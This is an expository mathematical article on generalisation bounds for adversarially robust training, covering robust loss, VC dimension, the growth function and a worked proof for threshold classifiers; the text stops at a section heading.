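# Generalisation bounds for adversarially robust training from VC dimension and the growth function

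## Clean loss, robust loss and the growth function

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a scan. A generalisation bound is a theorem about how much worse a trained classifier can do on new inputs than on its training examples. Ordinary training aims for the right label on each training example, while adversarially robust training also aims for the right label on every slightly altered copy of it. Most bounds for robust training rest on the growth function and the VC dimension, two measures of how rich a set of classifiers is, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970 for ordinary classification. In some settings these measures give equally strong guarantees for robust training, in others weaker ones, and in a few none.

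Researchers took up robust training because ordinary classifiers are easy to fool. Noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier change its answer, and Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives the further example of small stickers on traffic signs that mislead self-driving cars. A faint change can have a large effect because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. For some image the sum is 60. If we lower every pixel that has weight +1 by 0.01 and raise every pixel that has weight −1 by 0.01, the sum drops by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, to −40, and the answer changes to "no".

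### Perturbation sets and the two losses

The theory treats the source of such changes as an adversary with a fixed set of options. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) describe the setup in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. The learner picks a classifier using ordinary labelled examples, which the adversary does not alter. The adversary then replaces the input of a new example with a nearby one, and the classifier must label the replacement.

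The perturbation set of an input x consists of the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. It is usually the ball of radius r around x, meaning all inputs within distance r of x. For images, a standard distance is the largest change in any single pixel, so the ball contains every image whose pixels all lie within r of the original ones. A larger radius means a stronger adversary, and at r = 0 the ball contains only x and the problem is ordinary classification. The set need not be a ball. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, allow any rule that assigns a set of permitted substitutes to each input, and assume that the learner knows the rule.

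With labels 0 and 1, the clean loss of a classifier on an example is 1 if the classifier mislabels the unperturbed input and 0 otherwise. The robust loss is 1 if the classifier mislabels some point of the perturbation set, and 0 otherwise. One bad point in the ball is enough, however many good ones surround it. Take inputs that are single numbers, a radius of 0.5, and the classifier that answers 1 for numbers from 4 to 8 and 0 for all others:

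| Input | True label | Ball around the input | Clean loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 1 | 7.3 to 8.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.5 to 9.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier labels 7.8 correctly, but the adversary can push that input past 8. Over these four examples the average clean loss is 1/4 and the average robust loss is 1/2.

Averages of this kind over the training sample are called the clean training loss and the robust training loss (some papers call the latter the robust empirical risk). In use, the averages over the unknown distribution of examples are what matter. The clean risk is the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh example, and the robust risk is the probability that it mislabels some point in a fresh example's perturbation set. The learner can compute the training losses, at least in principle,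 but not the risks.

Robust empirical risk minimisation, or robust ERM, picks from a given class of classifiers one with the lowest robust training loss. Adversarial training, the usual method for neural networks, approximates this by fitting the model to the training examples together with altered copies chosen to make it err. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training as a heuristic for robust ERM, because the search for altered copies may miss the worst one. When it does, the loss reported during training is lower than the true robust training loss. The theorems concern exact robust ERM, but Montasser points to experiments showing the same kind of failure in practice, where adversarial training produced models with low robust loss on the training data and high robust risk.

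### What counts as success

A learner succeeds if its robust risk is within a chosen accuracy e of a benchmark, with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the sample. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples n that guarantees this for every distribution. In the realisable setting, some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, so the benchmark is zero. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and uses the lowest robust risk in the class as the benchmark.

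A problem can be realisable at a small radius, meaning that some classifier has zero robust loss, but not at a larger one. If two inputs with labels 0 and 1 lie less than 2r apart on the number line, their balls of radius r overlap, and any label a classifier assigns in the overlap is wrong for one of them.

A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members. Robust ERM is proper. A majority vote may not belong to the class. For example, suppose the class consists of all intervals, each answering 1 inside and 0 outside, and the intervals 0 to 10, 0 to 2 and 5 to 7 vote. The majority answers 1 from 0 to 2 and from 5 to 7, but 0 in between, which no single interval does. In ordinary classification, every learnable class has a proper learner that learns it. For robust learning, Montasser's thesis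 gives classes on which every proper learner fails.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

Suppose that someone names a single classifier before seeing any data. Its losses on the n training examples are then n independent draws of a quantity that is 0 or 1, and the risk is the average of that quantity over the distribution. Estimating the risk is like estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality says how good the estimate is: the probability that the training average differs from the risk by e or more is at most

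2 exp(−2ne²),

where exp(t) is 2.718… to the power t. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, turns this around to get the sample size for a wanted accuracy and failure probability:

n = ln(2/delta) / (2e²).

For an accuracy of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%, that gives 3.69 / 0.005, or 738 examples. An accuracy of 0.01 takes 25 times as many, about 18,400. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra examples than improving accuracy. At e = 0.05, lowering the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% only about doubles the sample, to 1,521.

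The inequality requires only independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, and it does not involve the input dimension p or the radius. The clean and robust losses both meet these conditions, so for one classifier fixed in advance, 738 examples give the same guarantee on the estimates of both risks. The guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin illustrates this limit with a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and then has to deal with tweets.

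### A classifier chosen after seeing the data

Training chooses a classifier after looking at the sample, which makes that classifier's training loss an unreliable estimate of its risk. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random, independently of one another, on a sample of ten examples. Each has probability 1/1,024 of getting all ten right, and the probability that at least one does is about 62%. If one does, a learner that minimises training loss will pick a classifier with training loss 0 and risk one half. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye.

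More data does not always solve the problem. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training input, so its training loss is always zero, provided that no input occurs twice with different labels. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calculates its risk when every input has label 1 with probability 0.9. The classifier errs when the neighbour's label and the true label disagree. This happens with probability about 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 at every sample size, whereas a classifier that always answers 1 errs with probability 0.1.

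The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which means that with high probability the training loss and the risk are close for every classifier in the class at once. This is more than Hoeffding's inequality gives. The guarantee therefore covers whichever classifier the learner chooses, regardless of how it was chosen. Uniform convergence also justifies robust ERM. If the gap between robust training loss and robust risk is at most e for every classifier, the chosen classifier's robust risk is at most its robust training loss plus e. That training loss is no higher than the best classifier's, which is at most the best classifier's robust risk plus e. Robust ERM therefore comes within 2e of the best robust risk in the class.

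For a finite class of M classifiers, uniform convergence follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which says that the probability that any of M bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. It therefore suffices to apply Hoeffding's inequality with delta/M in place of delta, and the required sample size becomes ln(2M/delta) / (2e²). With e and delta at 0.05 as before, a thousand classifiers need 2,120 examples and a million need 3,501. The sample size grows only logarithmically with M, but this is still too fast when M grows exponentially with the sample. Seldin's example is a class that contains every possible rule for guessing, from a student's ID number, whether the student's birthday falls on an even day. There are 2n students and a sample of n, so the class has 2^(2n) rules, and one of them fits the sample perfectly. But at least half the students are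 not in the sample, and on those the rule does no better than chance, so its risk is at least 1/4 on average. The union bound allows a gap of 0.83 here, which is valid but too loose to be useful.

### Growth function, shattering and VC dimension

Most classes of interest are infinite because their members have real-valued parameters, so ln M is infinite too. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting label patterns instead of classifiers. Classifiers that give the same labels to a sample of n inputs have the same clean training loss, so the sample provides no basis for choosing between them. The growth function of a class is the largest number of distinct 0/1 label patterns that the class can produce on n points, over all placements of the points.

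Take intervals on the number line again. They produce both patterns on one point and all four on two points. On three points they produce seven of the eight, missing only 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer two points also contains the middle one. An interval picks out either nothing or an unbroken run of points, and n points have n(n+1)/2 such runs, so the growth function is n(n+1)/2 + 1. For 100 points, that is 5,051 of the 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible patterns.

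A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible 0/1 pattern on them. The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that it can shatter, or infinity if there is no largest number. Intervals have VC dimension 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that shattering requires the class to separate the same points correctly under every labelling, not just one. For the VC dimension to be at least n, the class only needs to shatter one set of n points. For example, straight lines in the plane, with one label on each side, cannot produce all eight patterns on three points in a row, but they can on the corners of a triangle, so their VC dimension is at least 3. More generally, halfspaces in p dimensions have VC dimension p + 1.

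The VC dimension matches the number of parameters for halfspaces, but not in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the standard counterexample, a class of sine waves with a single real parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension. A wave that oscillates fast enough can match any pattern of labels on suitably placed points.

Up to n = d the growth function equals 2^n. The Sauer-Shelah lemma describes what happens afterwards. If the VC dimension is d, then for every n at least as large as d the growth function is at most

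(en/d)^d,

where e stands for Euler's number 2.718…, in this expression only; elsewhere it is the accuracy. The number of patterns thus doubles with each new point as far as d points, and from there on it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d. No class grows at a rate between these two.

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the lemma from Alain Pajor's result that the number of patterns a class produces on a set of points is at most the number of subsets of those points that the class shatters, including the empty subset. A class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d members, so the number of patterns on n points is at most the number of subsets with d or fewer members. A standard estimate bounds that number by (en/d)^d. On three points, intervals shatter the empty subset, three single points and three pairs, which makes seven subsets and matches the seven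 patterns found above. For intervals, the subset count equals the number of patterns at every n, but (en/d)^d is looser. With n = 10 and d = 2, the subset count is 56 and the formula gives about 185.

The growth function takes over the role of M, and with it the bound works for infinite classes. In Seldin's version, with probability at least 1 − delta, every classifier in the class has a clean risk of at most its clean training loss plus

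√( 8 ln(2G(2n)/delta) / n ),

where G is the growth function. It appears at 2n because the proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary one of the same size. If G(2n) is polynomial in n, its logarithm grows slowly and the whole term shrinks to zero. If G(2n) is 2^(2n), the term stays above 3 for ever and bounds nothing. For intervals with n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05 it comes to about 0.135, against 0.012 for a single classifier fixed in advance. Some of that difference is the real cost of choosing from an infinite class, and some is slack in the proof.

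Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced the argument in 1968 and published it in full in 1971, as a result on when observed frequencies converge to probabilities for many events at once. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) states their theorem as a bound of 8 × (2.718n/d)^d × exp(−ne²/32) on the probability of a gap larger than e somewhere in the class. The polynomial factor grows more slowly with n than the exponential factor shrinks, so the bound tends to zero. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the lemma in 1972, in work on quite different problems. The connection with learning became exact in the 1980s. For ordinary classification, a class is learnable from a finite number of examples, uniformly over distributions, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

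### The robust loss class

The growth function counts the ways a class can label the sample points. This is enough for the clean loss, because once the true labels are fixed, the predicted labels and the losses determine each other. The predicted labels at the sample points don't determine the robust training loss, which also depends on how the classifier labels nearby points. For example, suppose the input 6 has label 1, the radius is 0.5, and two classifiers predict 1 exactly on the intervals 4 to 8 and 5.8 to 6.2. Both predict 1 at 6, but the first has robust loss 0 there and the second has robust loss 1, because the adversary can move 6 to 6.4, which is outside the second interval.

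We therefore count patterns of robust losses. Each classifier in the original class defines a function that maps a labelled example to its robust loss, and these functions form the robust loss class. The VC dimension of this class is the robust VC dimension D, which some papers call the adversarial VC dimension. It is the largest number of labelled examples on which the classifiers produce every possible pattern of robust losses.

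Cullina and colleagues reach the same quantity by building the adversary into the classifier. Their corrupted classifier outputs 1 at x if the original outputs 1 on the whole perturbation set, and 0 if the original outputs 0 on the whole set. If the original outputs both labels on the set, the corrupted classifier outputs a special symbol that counts as wrong whatever the true label is. For example, if the original outputs 1 on the interval from 4 to 8 and the radius is 0.5, the corrupted classifier outputs 1 from 4.5 to 7.5, 0 below 3.5 or above 8.5, and the special symbol in the two strips between. The robust loss of the original classifier equals the clean loss of the corrupted one, so the classical proofs carry over nearly word for word.

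They work with D in place of d. Montasser's thesis shows that a constant times (D + ln(1/delta)) / e² examples are enough for the robust training loss and the robust risk to be within e of each other for every classifier in the class, and hence for robust ERM to succeed. Cullina and colleagues proved a bound with an extra logarithmic factor, which they note a finer argument can improve.

A finite D is thus a sufficient condition, and the bound depends on how large D is. D can be smaller or larger than d. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the radius is 10. Every ball then covers the whole range, so an interval that gives both answers within that range has robust loss 1 on every example. Only the two constant answers can do better, so any sample has at most three loss patterns and D is 1, although intervals have d = 2. D can be larger than d because each robust loss depends on the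 classifier's behaviour at every point of a perturbation set, and Cullina and colleagues construct classes for which D exceeds d by an arbitrarily large amount. For a given class, we therefore need to know how D compares with d as the perturbation set changes from a short list of altered inputs to a full ball, and as the radius of the ball grows.

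## Why the robust training loss bounds the clean loss

A guarantee of robustness depends on the robust VC dimension D, but a guarantee on clean risk alone need not. The adversary may choose the unperturbed input, so the robust training loss is at least as large as the clean training loss. A classifier with low robust training loss therefore also has low clean risk, provided that the sample is large compared with the ordinary VC dimension d, even when D is infinite.

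### The inequality for a single example

Take any classifier and any labelled example whose input x belongs to its own perturbation set, as the centre of a ball always does. If the classifier mislabels x, the perturbation set contains a mislabelled point, x itself, and the robust loss is 1. If the classifier labels x correctly, the clean loss is 0 and the robust loss cannot be lower. In both cases

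clean loss ≤ robust loss.

Averaging preserves the inequality, so the clean training loss is at most the robust training loss on every sample, and the clean risk is at most the robust risk under every distribution. This holds for any class, input dimension and shape of the perturbation set. The reverse inequality can fail, since the input 7.8 from earlier has a clean loss of 0 and a robust loss of 1.

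The same reasoning applies to two adversaries when every perturbation set of the weaker one lies inside the corresponding set of the stronger one. Cullina and colleagues prove that each classifier's robust risk against the weaker adversary is then at most its robust risk against the stronger one, because any point in the smaller set that defeats the classifier is also in the larger set. Balls grow with their radius r, so a fixed classifier's robust loss never falls as r increases, and at r = 0 it equals the clean loss. The lowest robust risk in the class therefore never falls as r increases either, and an upper bound on a classifier's robust risk at one radius also holds at every smaller radius.

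This ordering applies to losses and not to sample sizes, since D can fall as the radius grows.

### Two routes to a bound on clean risk

Write T(d) for the complexity term in the ordinary Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound. It depends on d, the sample size n and the failure probability delta, and the proof for thresholds on a line will show how large it is. With probability at least 1 − delta, every classifier in the class satisfies

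clean risk ≤ clean training loss + T(d) ≤ robust training loss + T(d).

This argument, the clean route, applies the ordinary theorem and then the inequality above to each training example. The adversary enters only in the second step, which is deterministic, so the perturbation sets can be infinite and of any shape, as long as each contains its own input. Because the bound is uniform over the class, the learner need not find its classifier by exact robust ERM. For intervals with 10,000 examples and delta = 0.05, the generalisation term came to about 0.135, so a robust training loss of 0.04 guarantees a clean risk of at most about 0.175.

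The robust route applies the inequality to the risks instead:

clean risk ≤ robust risk ≤ robust training loss + T(D).

This argument gives no bound if D is infinite, which can happen even when d = 1. When it does give a bound, it guarantees robustness as well as clean accuracy.

The clean route usually gives the tighter bound on clean risk, but not always. For the earlier example of intervals on inputs between 0 and 10 with a radius of 10, any sample has at most three loss patterns. Replacing the growth function with 3 in the earlier formula gives a term of about 0.062, less than half of 0.135. If nearly all labels are 1, the classifier that always predicts 1 has a low robust training loss, and the robust route gives the tighter bound on its clean risk.

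Within the clean route, radius zero always gives the tightest bound, because T(d) does not change with r and the robust training loss of a given classifier never decreases as r grows. Someone who has trained a classifier robustly but wants only a clean guarantee should therefore use the clean training loss in the bound. Computing it takes one pass over the training data.

The benefit of a larger radius is the guarantee on robust risk. A larger radius can also lead training to a different and occasionally more accurate classifier. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) cites AdvProp, which lowered clean error by training with small perturbations and a suitable rescaling of the network's internal signals. Neither route predicts this gain, because d is the same for every radius.

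### An example on the line

Suppose half of all examples are negative, with inputs uniform on [0, 0.4], and half are positive, with inputs uniform on [0.6, 1]. The classifier labels an input positive if it is at least 0.5 and negative otherwise. It makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, so its clean risk is 0.

At radius r, the adversary can push a negative input over the threshold if the input is at least 0.5 − r. At r = 0.1, only the point 0.4 qualifies, and it has probability zero. At r = 0.2, the inputs from 0.3 to 0.4 qualify, which is a quarter of the negatives. At r = 0.3, the inputs from 0.2 to 0.4 qualify, which is half. By symmetry, the same fractions of positives are vulnerable, so the robust risk is 0, 0.25 and 0.5 at these three radii.

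No other classifier does better at r = 0.2, whether or not it is a threshold. We can pair each negative input x between 0.2 and 0.4 with the positive input x + 0.4. The balls around both inputs contain x + 0.2, so at least one member of each pair has robust loss 1. The pairs cover half of all examples, so the robust risk is at least 0.25.

The table compares the threshold 0.5 with the thresholds that robust ERM would favour if it had unlimited data.

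| Radius | Robust risk of threshold 0.5 | Thresholds with the lowest robust risk | Their clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | all | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.2 or below, 0.8 or above | 0.25 to 0.5 |

At r = 0.1 robust training helps because it picks the threshold in the middle of the gap, while clean training gives thresholds 0.41 and 0.5 the same loss. At r = 0.3 every threshold has robust risk 0.5, including those that give all inputs the same label, so the robust loss cannot be used to choose between them. At r = 0.4 robust ERM picks thresholds that mislabel at least a quarter of unperturbed inputs instead of the perfect threshold. The clean route remains valid throughout, but at r = 0.4 its bound on the clean risk of threshold 0.5 is at best roughly 0.75, while the true clean risk is 0.

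### Clean risk plus boundary risk

The gap between the two risks has a simple form. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust risk into two parts:

robust risk = clean risk + boundary risk.

The boundary risk is the probability that the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels some other point of the ball around x. An example has robust loss 1 when the classifier either mislabels x or labels x correctly and errs elsewhere in the ball. These cases are mutually exclusive, so the robust risk is the clean risk plus the boundary risk. In the example on the line, threshold 0.5 has clean risk 0, so all of its robust risk is boundary risk. The robust training loss splits the same way, so replacing the clean training loss with the robust one in the clean route loosens the bound by exactly the boundary part of the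 training loss.

Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method, TRADES, which minimises a smooth stand-in for the clean loss plus a weighted penalty for changes in the classifier's output within the ball around x. The penalty does not involve the label, so unlabelled data can help to estimate it. When they raised the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

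How much of this extra clean error is unavoidable depends on the data and the hypothesis class. For inputs drawn from two Gaussian distributions, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training can settle on a classifier with strictly more clean error than the best one, even with unlimited data.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a milder conclusion for a learner that can use any classifier. They use the fact that adversarial training is equivalent to minimising the clean risk plus a penalty on the size of the decision boundary. Under conditions on the data that make the best clean classifier unique, they prove that the robust classifier's decision region is within a constant times √r of the best clean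 one, or a constant times r if the boundary is smooth. The distance between the two regions therefore vanishes as the radius r shrinks.

The finite-sample version of the result needs on the order of (1/r)^(Cp) examples, where p is the input dimension and C is between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2, r = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is already about 10^20. A learner can avoid this dependence on dimension by using a class with small d, but that class may contain no classifier that is both accurate and robust.

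### Perturbation sets that omit the input, and labels that change

The inequality requires x to be in its own perturbation set. The general theory does not guarantee this, since both Cullina and colleagues and Montasser require only that each set be nonempty. For example, if a sensor is accurate while the training data are collected but reads 0.2 too high in use, the perturbation set of x contains only the point x + 0.2. In the example on the line, after this shift, the negatives lie between 0.2 and 0.6 and the positives between 0.8 and 1.2, so a threshold at 0.7 has robust risk 0. On unperturbed inputs, the same threshold mislabels the positives between 0.6 and 0.7, so its clean risk is 0.125 and the robust training loss does not bound the clean loss.

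Adding x to each perturbation set restores the inequality. The adversary can then choose x or x + 0.2, and the threshold 0.6 has zero loss on both. The enlarged sets can have a different D, which matters for the robust route. Comparisons between nested sets hold whether or not the sets contain x.

A different problem arises when the ball around x contains inputs whose true label differs from that of x. The robust loss requires the classifier to predict the label of x throughout the ball, so a classifier that is right everywhere can have a high robust loss. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width r with alternating labels. Every ball of radius r reaches into a neighbouring strip, so the perfect classifier has clean risk 0 and robust risk 1. The classifier that always answers "positive" has clean and robust risk 1/2, so a learner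 that minimises robust risk will choose it over the perfect one. The inequality still holds for both classifiers, but for the perfect one it bounds a clean risk of 0 by 1, and the robust risk no longer measures anything that a user would want to be low.

### Surrogate losses

Training algorithms do not minimise the 0/1 loss directly, since it jumps between two values and gives no direction for improvement. They minimise a smooth surrogate, usually the cross-entropy, which is −ln q when the classifier gives probability q to the true label. If the classifier mislabels a point, some other label has at least as much probability as the true one, so q is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.693. Hence

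0/1 loss ≤ cross-entropy / 0.693.

The factor disappears if the logarithm has base 2, as in the version that Zhang and colleagues use. The inequality holds at every point of the ball, so it also holds for the largest values over the ball. If the largest cross-entropy in each ball, measured with the natural logarithm, averages 0.1 over the sample, then the robust training loss is at most about 0.144, and either route can start from that bound.

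A low surrogate loss is therefore good evidence of low robust risk, but minimising the surrogate need not minimise that risk. In ordinary classification, minimising a common surrogate such as the logistic loss does minimise the classification risk in the limit. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites a proof by Meunier and others that no convex surrogate guarantees this for robust classification under every distribution. So the argument that robust ERM comes close to the best classifier in the class fails, but the upper bound on the trained classifier's risk does not depend on that argument.

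The surrogate causes more trouble when the adversary uses it. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example with ten classes. At one point of the ball, the classifier gives probability 0.11 to the true label, 0.09 to another and 0.10 to each of the remaining eight. It classifies this point correctly, but the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11, or 2.21. At another point, the true label has probability 0.49 and a wrong label has 0.51. The classifier errs there, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first point, and checking for an error there gives a robust loss of 0 instead of 1.

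Robey and colleagues propose that the adversary should maximise the margin of error, the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the true one. This quantity is positive exactly when the classifier errs, so its true maximum over the ball determines the robust loss. Networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 did not show robust overfitting, in which further adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training data but raises it on new data. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is caused by using the wrong surrogate. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead cite robust overfitting as one sign that the classical theory does not carry over to robust learning. The CIFAR-10 result is evidence that the surrogate played a role in that experiment, but it cannot rule out a failure of uniform convergence for other hypothesis classes, where that failure has been proved for the exact robust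 loss.

### Attacks and certificates

Even with the right objective, the search for altered copies can miss the worst one, which makes the reported training loss too low. The standard search, projected gradient descent, moves the input step by step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. If the search finds a point that the classifier mislabels, the robust loss is 1, but if it finds none, the robust loss may still be 1.

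A weak attack can greatly underestimate the robust risk. In the example on the line, the threshold 0.5 has robust risk 0.5 at r = 0.3, but an attack that tries one random point in each ball finds an error on only one example in twelve, which gives an estimate of about 0.083. Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread for a real network. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers kept 81.6% accuracy under one attack, 61.4% under another and 56.4% under projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps, all at the same radius. Its true robust accuracy on those images is therefore at most 56.4%. Researchers now combine several attacks for this reason, and *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) treats the best-known combination, AutoAttack, as a close estimate of the robust risk from below.

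An underestimate affects the two routes differently. Suppose that the attack also tries the unperturbed input. Then

clean training loss ≤ attack-based training loss ≤ robust training loss,

and the clean route works with the middle figure as well as with the last. The robust route does not, because it needs a number at least as large as the true robust training loss. With an attack-based loss of 0.04 the clean risk is still at most 0.04 + T(d), but the robust risk could be close to 1. It is possible to prove generalisation for the attack itself, and *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) does so in the realisable setting. The guarantee then covers future inputs altered by that particular attack, and a user who faces a stronger attacker gets nothing from it.

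The robust route therefore needs either the exact robust loss or a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on that loss. For linear classifiers, the exact value is easy to compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the distance from an input to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the size of the weights. In the image example, with 10,000 weights of +1 or −1 and a score of 60, the distance is 60 / 10,000 = 0.006, measured by the largest change in any pixel. We therefore know without a search that no attack with a smaller radius can succeed on that image.

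For other models, a limit on how fast the output can change will serve. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider predictors with a numerical output and squared loss. If moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r, then the prediction error at any training example grows by at most L × r inside the ball, and

robust training loss ≤ (√(clean training loss) + L × r)².

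With a clean training loss of 0.01, L = 1 and r = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.04. The robust risk can still be higher, because it is at least as high as the clean risk, and with noisy labels no predictor can have a clean squared risk below the noise level. If the noise level is 0.25, the predictor in this example has a robust risk of at least 0.25, which exceeds its robust training loss by at least 0.21. This gap is unavoidable for a smooth predictor that fits noisy labels this closely, even though its low robust training loss is certified.

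## Thresholds on a line: the full proof in the simplest case

The robust route bounds the robust risk by the robust training loss plus a term T(D), where D is the robust VC dimension. For threshold classifiers on the number line, we can work out D by hand and prove the bound in four steps. Only one step is specific to thresholds, the one that counts the loss patterns they produce, so the same proof covers every class and every perturbation set.

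A threshold classifier labels an input x positive if x is at least t, and negative otherwise. The class contains one such classifier for every real number t, and the adversary may move an input by at most r in either direction.

### Where the robust loss flips

For a positive example at x, the adversary's best move is down to x − r, because a threshold labels inputs below t negative. The robust loss is therefore 0 if t ≤ x − r and 1 otherwise. For a negative example at x, the best move is up to x + r, so the robust loss is 1 if t ≤ x + r and 0 otherwise. As t increases, the loss on each example therefore changes exactly once.

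A sample of n examples therefore has at most n flip points, which cut the line into at most n + 1 pieces. Two thresholds in the same piece have the same robust loss on every example. Here are the patterns for negative examples at 1 and 4 and positive examples at 2 and 6, with the losses listed in the order of the inputs 1, 2, 4, 6:

| Thresholds at r = 0.4 | Losses | Thresholds at r = 0.8 | Losses |
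|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | up to 1.2 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 1.6 to 4.4 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1.8 to 4.8 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4.4 to 5.6 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| above 5.6 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | above 5.2 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Doubling the radius replaces one pattern with another, but there are still five out of a possible sixteen. At r = 0 the flip points are the inputs themselves, so the clean loss also has at most n + 1 patterns. *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (Karlin, 2017) gives the same count for initial intervals, the mirror images of thresholds. The growth function of the robust loss class is thus n + 1 at every radius. Two examples never produce all four patterns, so D = d = 1.

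If we move every positive example down by r and every negative example up by r, each threshold's clean loss on the moved data equals its robust loss on the original data. Robust ERM over thresholds is therefore ordinary ERM on the moved data, which the learner can compute because it is given r and the labels.

### The proof

Call the difference between a threshold's robust training loss and its robust risk its gap, ignoring the sign. The claim is that the probability that some threshold has a gap larger than e is at most

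4 (2n + 1) exp(−ne²/8).

Having only n + 1 loss patterns on the sample does not prove this directly, because two thresholds with the same training losses can have different risks over the whole distribution. The proof therefore compares the sample with a second sample instead of with the distribution.

**A second sample.** Imagine drawing n further examples from the same distribution. The literature calls them the ghost sample, because nobody has to collect them. Suppose that some threshold has a gap larger than e on the real sample, and pick one such threshold. The choice depends only on the real sample, so for the ghost sample this threshold is fixed in advance. Its average robust loss on the ghost sample has a variance of at most 1/(4n), and by Chebyshev's inequality it lies more than e/2 from the risk with probability at most 1/(ne²). That is at most one half whenever ne² is at least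 2, the condition under which *Statistical Learning Theory* also states this step. (If ne² is below 2, the claimed bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially.) So with probability at least one half the ghost average is within e/2 of the risk, and then the two samples' averages differ by more than e/2. It follows that

P(some gap exceeds e) ≤ 2 × P(for some threshold, the two averages differ by more than e/2).

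The distribution has now dropped out of the event, which concerns only 2n examples.

**Random swaps.** We pair the i-th real example with the i-th ghost example, then toss a fair coin for each pair and swap its two members if the coin lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the swaps do not change the probability of any event. We can therefore hold the 2n examples fixed and treat the coin tosses as the only source of randomness.

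**Counting patterns.** On 2n fixed examples, thresholds produce at most 2n + 1 patterns of robust losses. A threshold's pattern determines its two averages after any set of swaps. By the union bound, the probability that the two averages differ by more than e/2 for some threshold is therefore at most 2n + 1 times the largest such probability for a single pattern.

**Coin tosses.** For a fixed pattern, swapping the members of a pair changes nothing if both have the same loss. If one has loss 1 and the other loss 0, the coin toss determines which sample receives the error. The difference between the two samples' error counts therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads minus the number of tails in at most n fair tosses. The samples' average losses differ by more than e/2 only if this difference exceeds ne/2 in absolute value. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at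 most 2 exp(−ne²/8).

Multiplying the three factors 2, 2n + 1 and 2 exp(−ne²/8) gives the claim. With n = 10,000 and e = 0.107, heads and tails would have to differ by more than 535 in at most 10,000 tosses, when the typical difference is about 100. The probability of this is at most 1.2 in a million for one pattern, 0.024 for all 20,001 patterns, and 0.049 after the doubling from the ghost sample.

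Seldin shuffles all 2n examples and splits them in half instead of swapping within pairs, and gets the same exponent. An upper bound on the risk only requires controlling the gap in one direction, which replaces the 4 with a 2. For thresholds at n = 10,000, this lowers the bound from 0.107 to 0.104.

### Any class and any perturbation set

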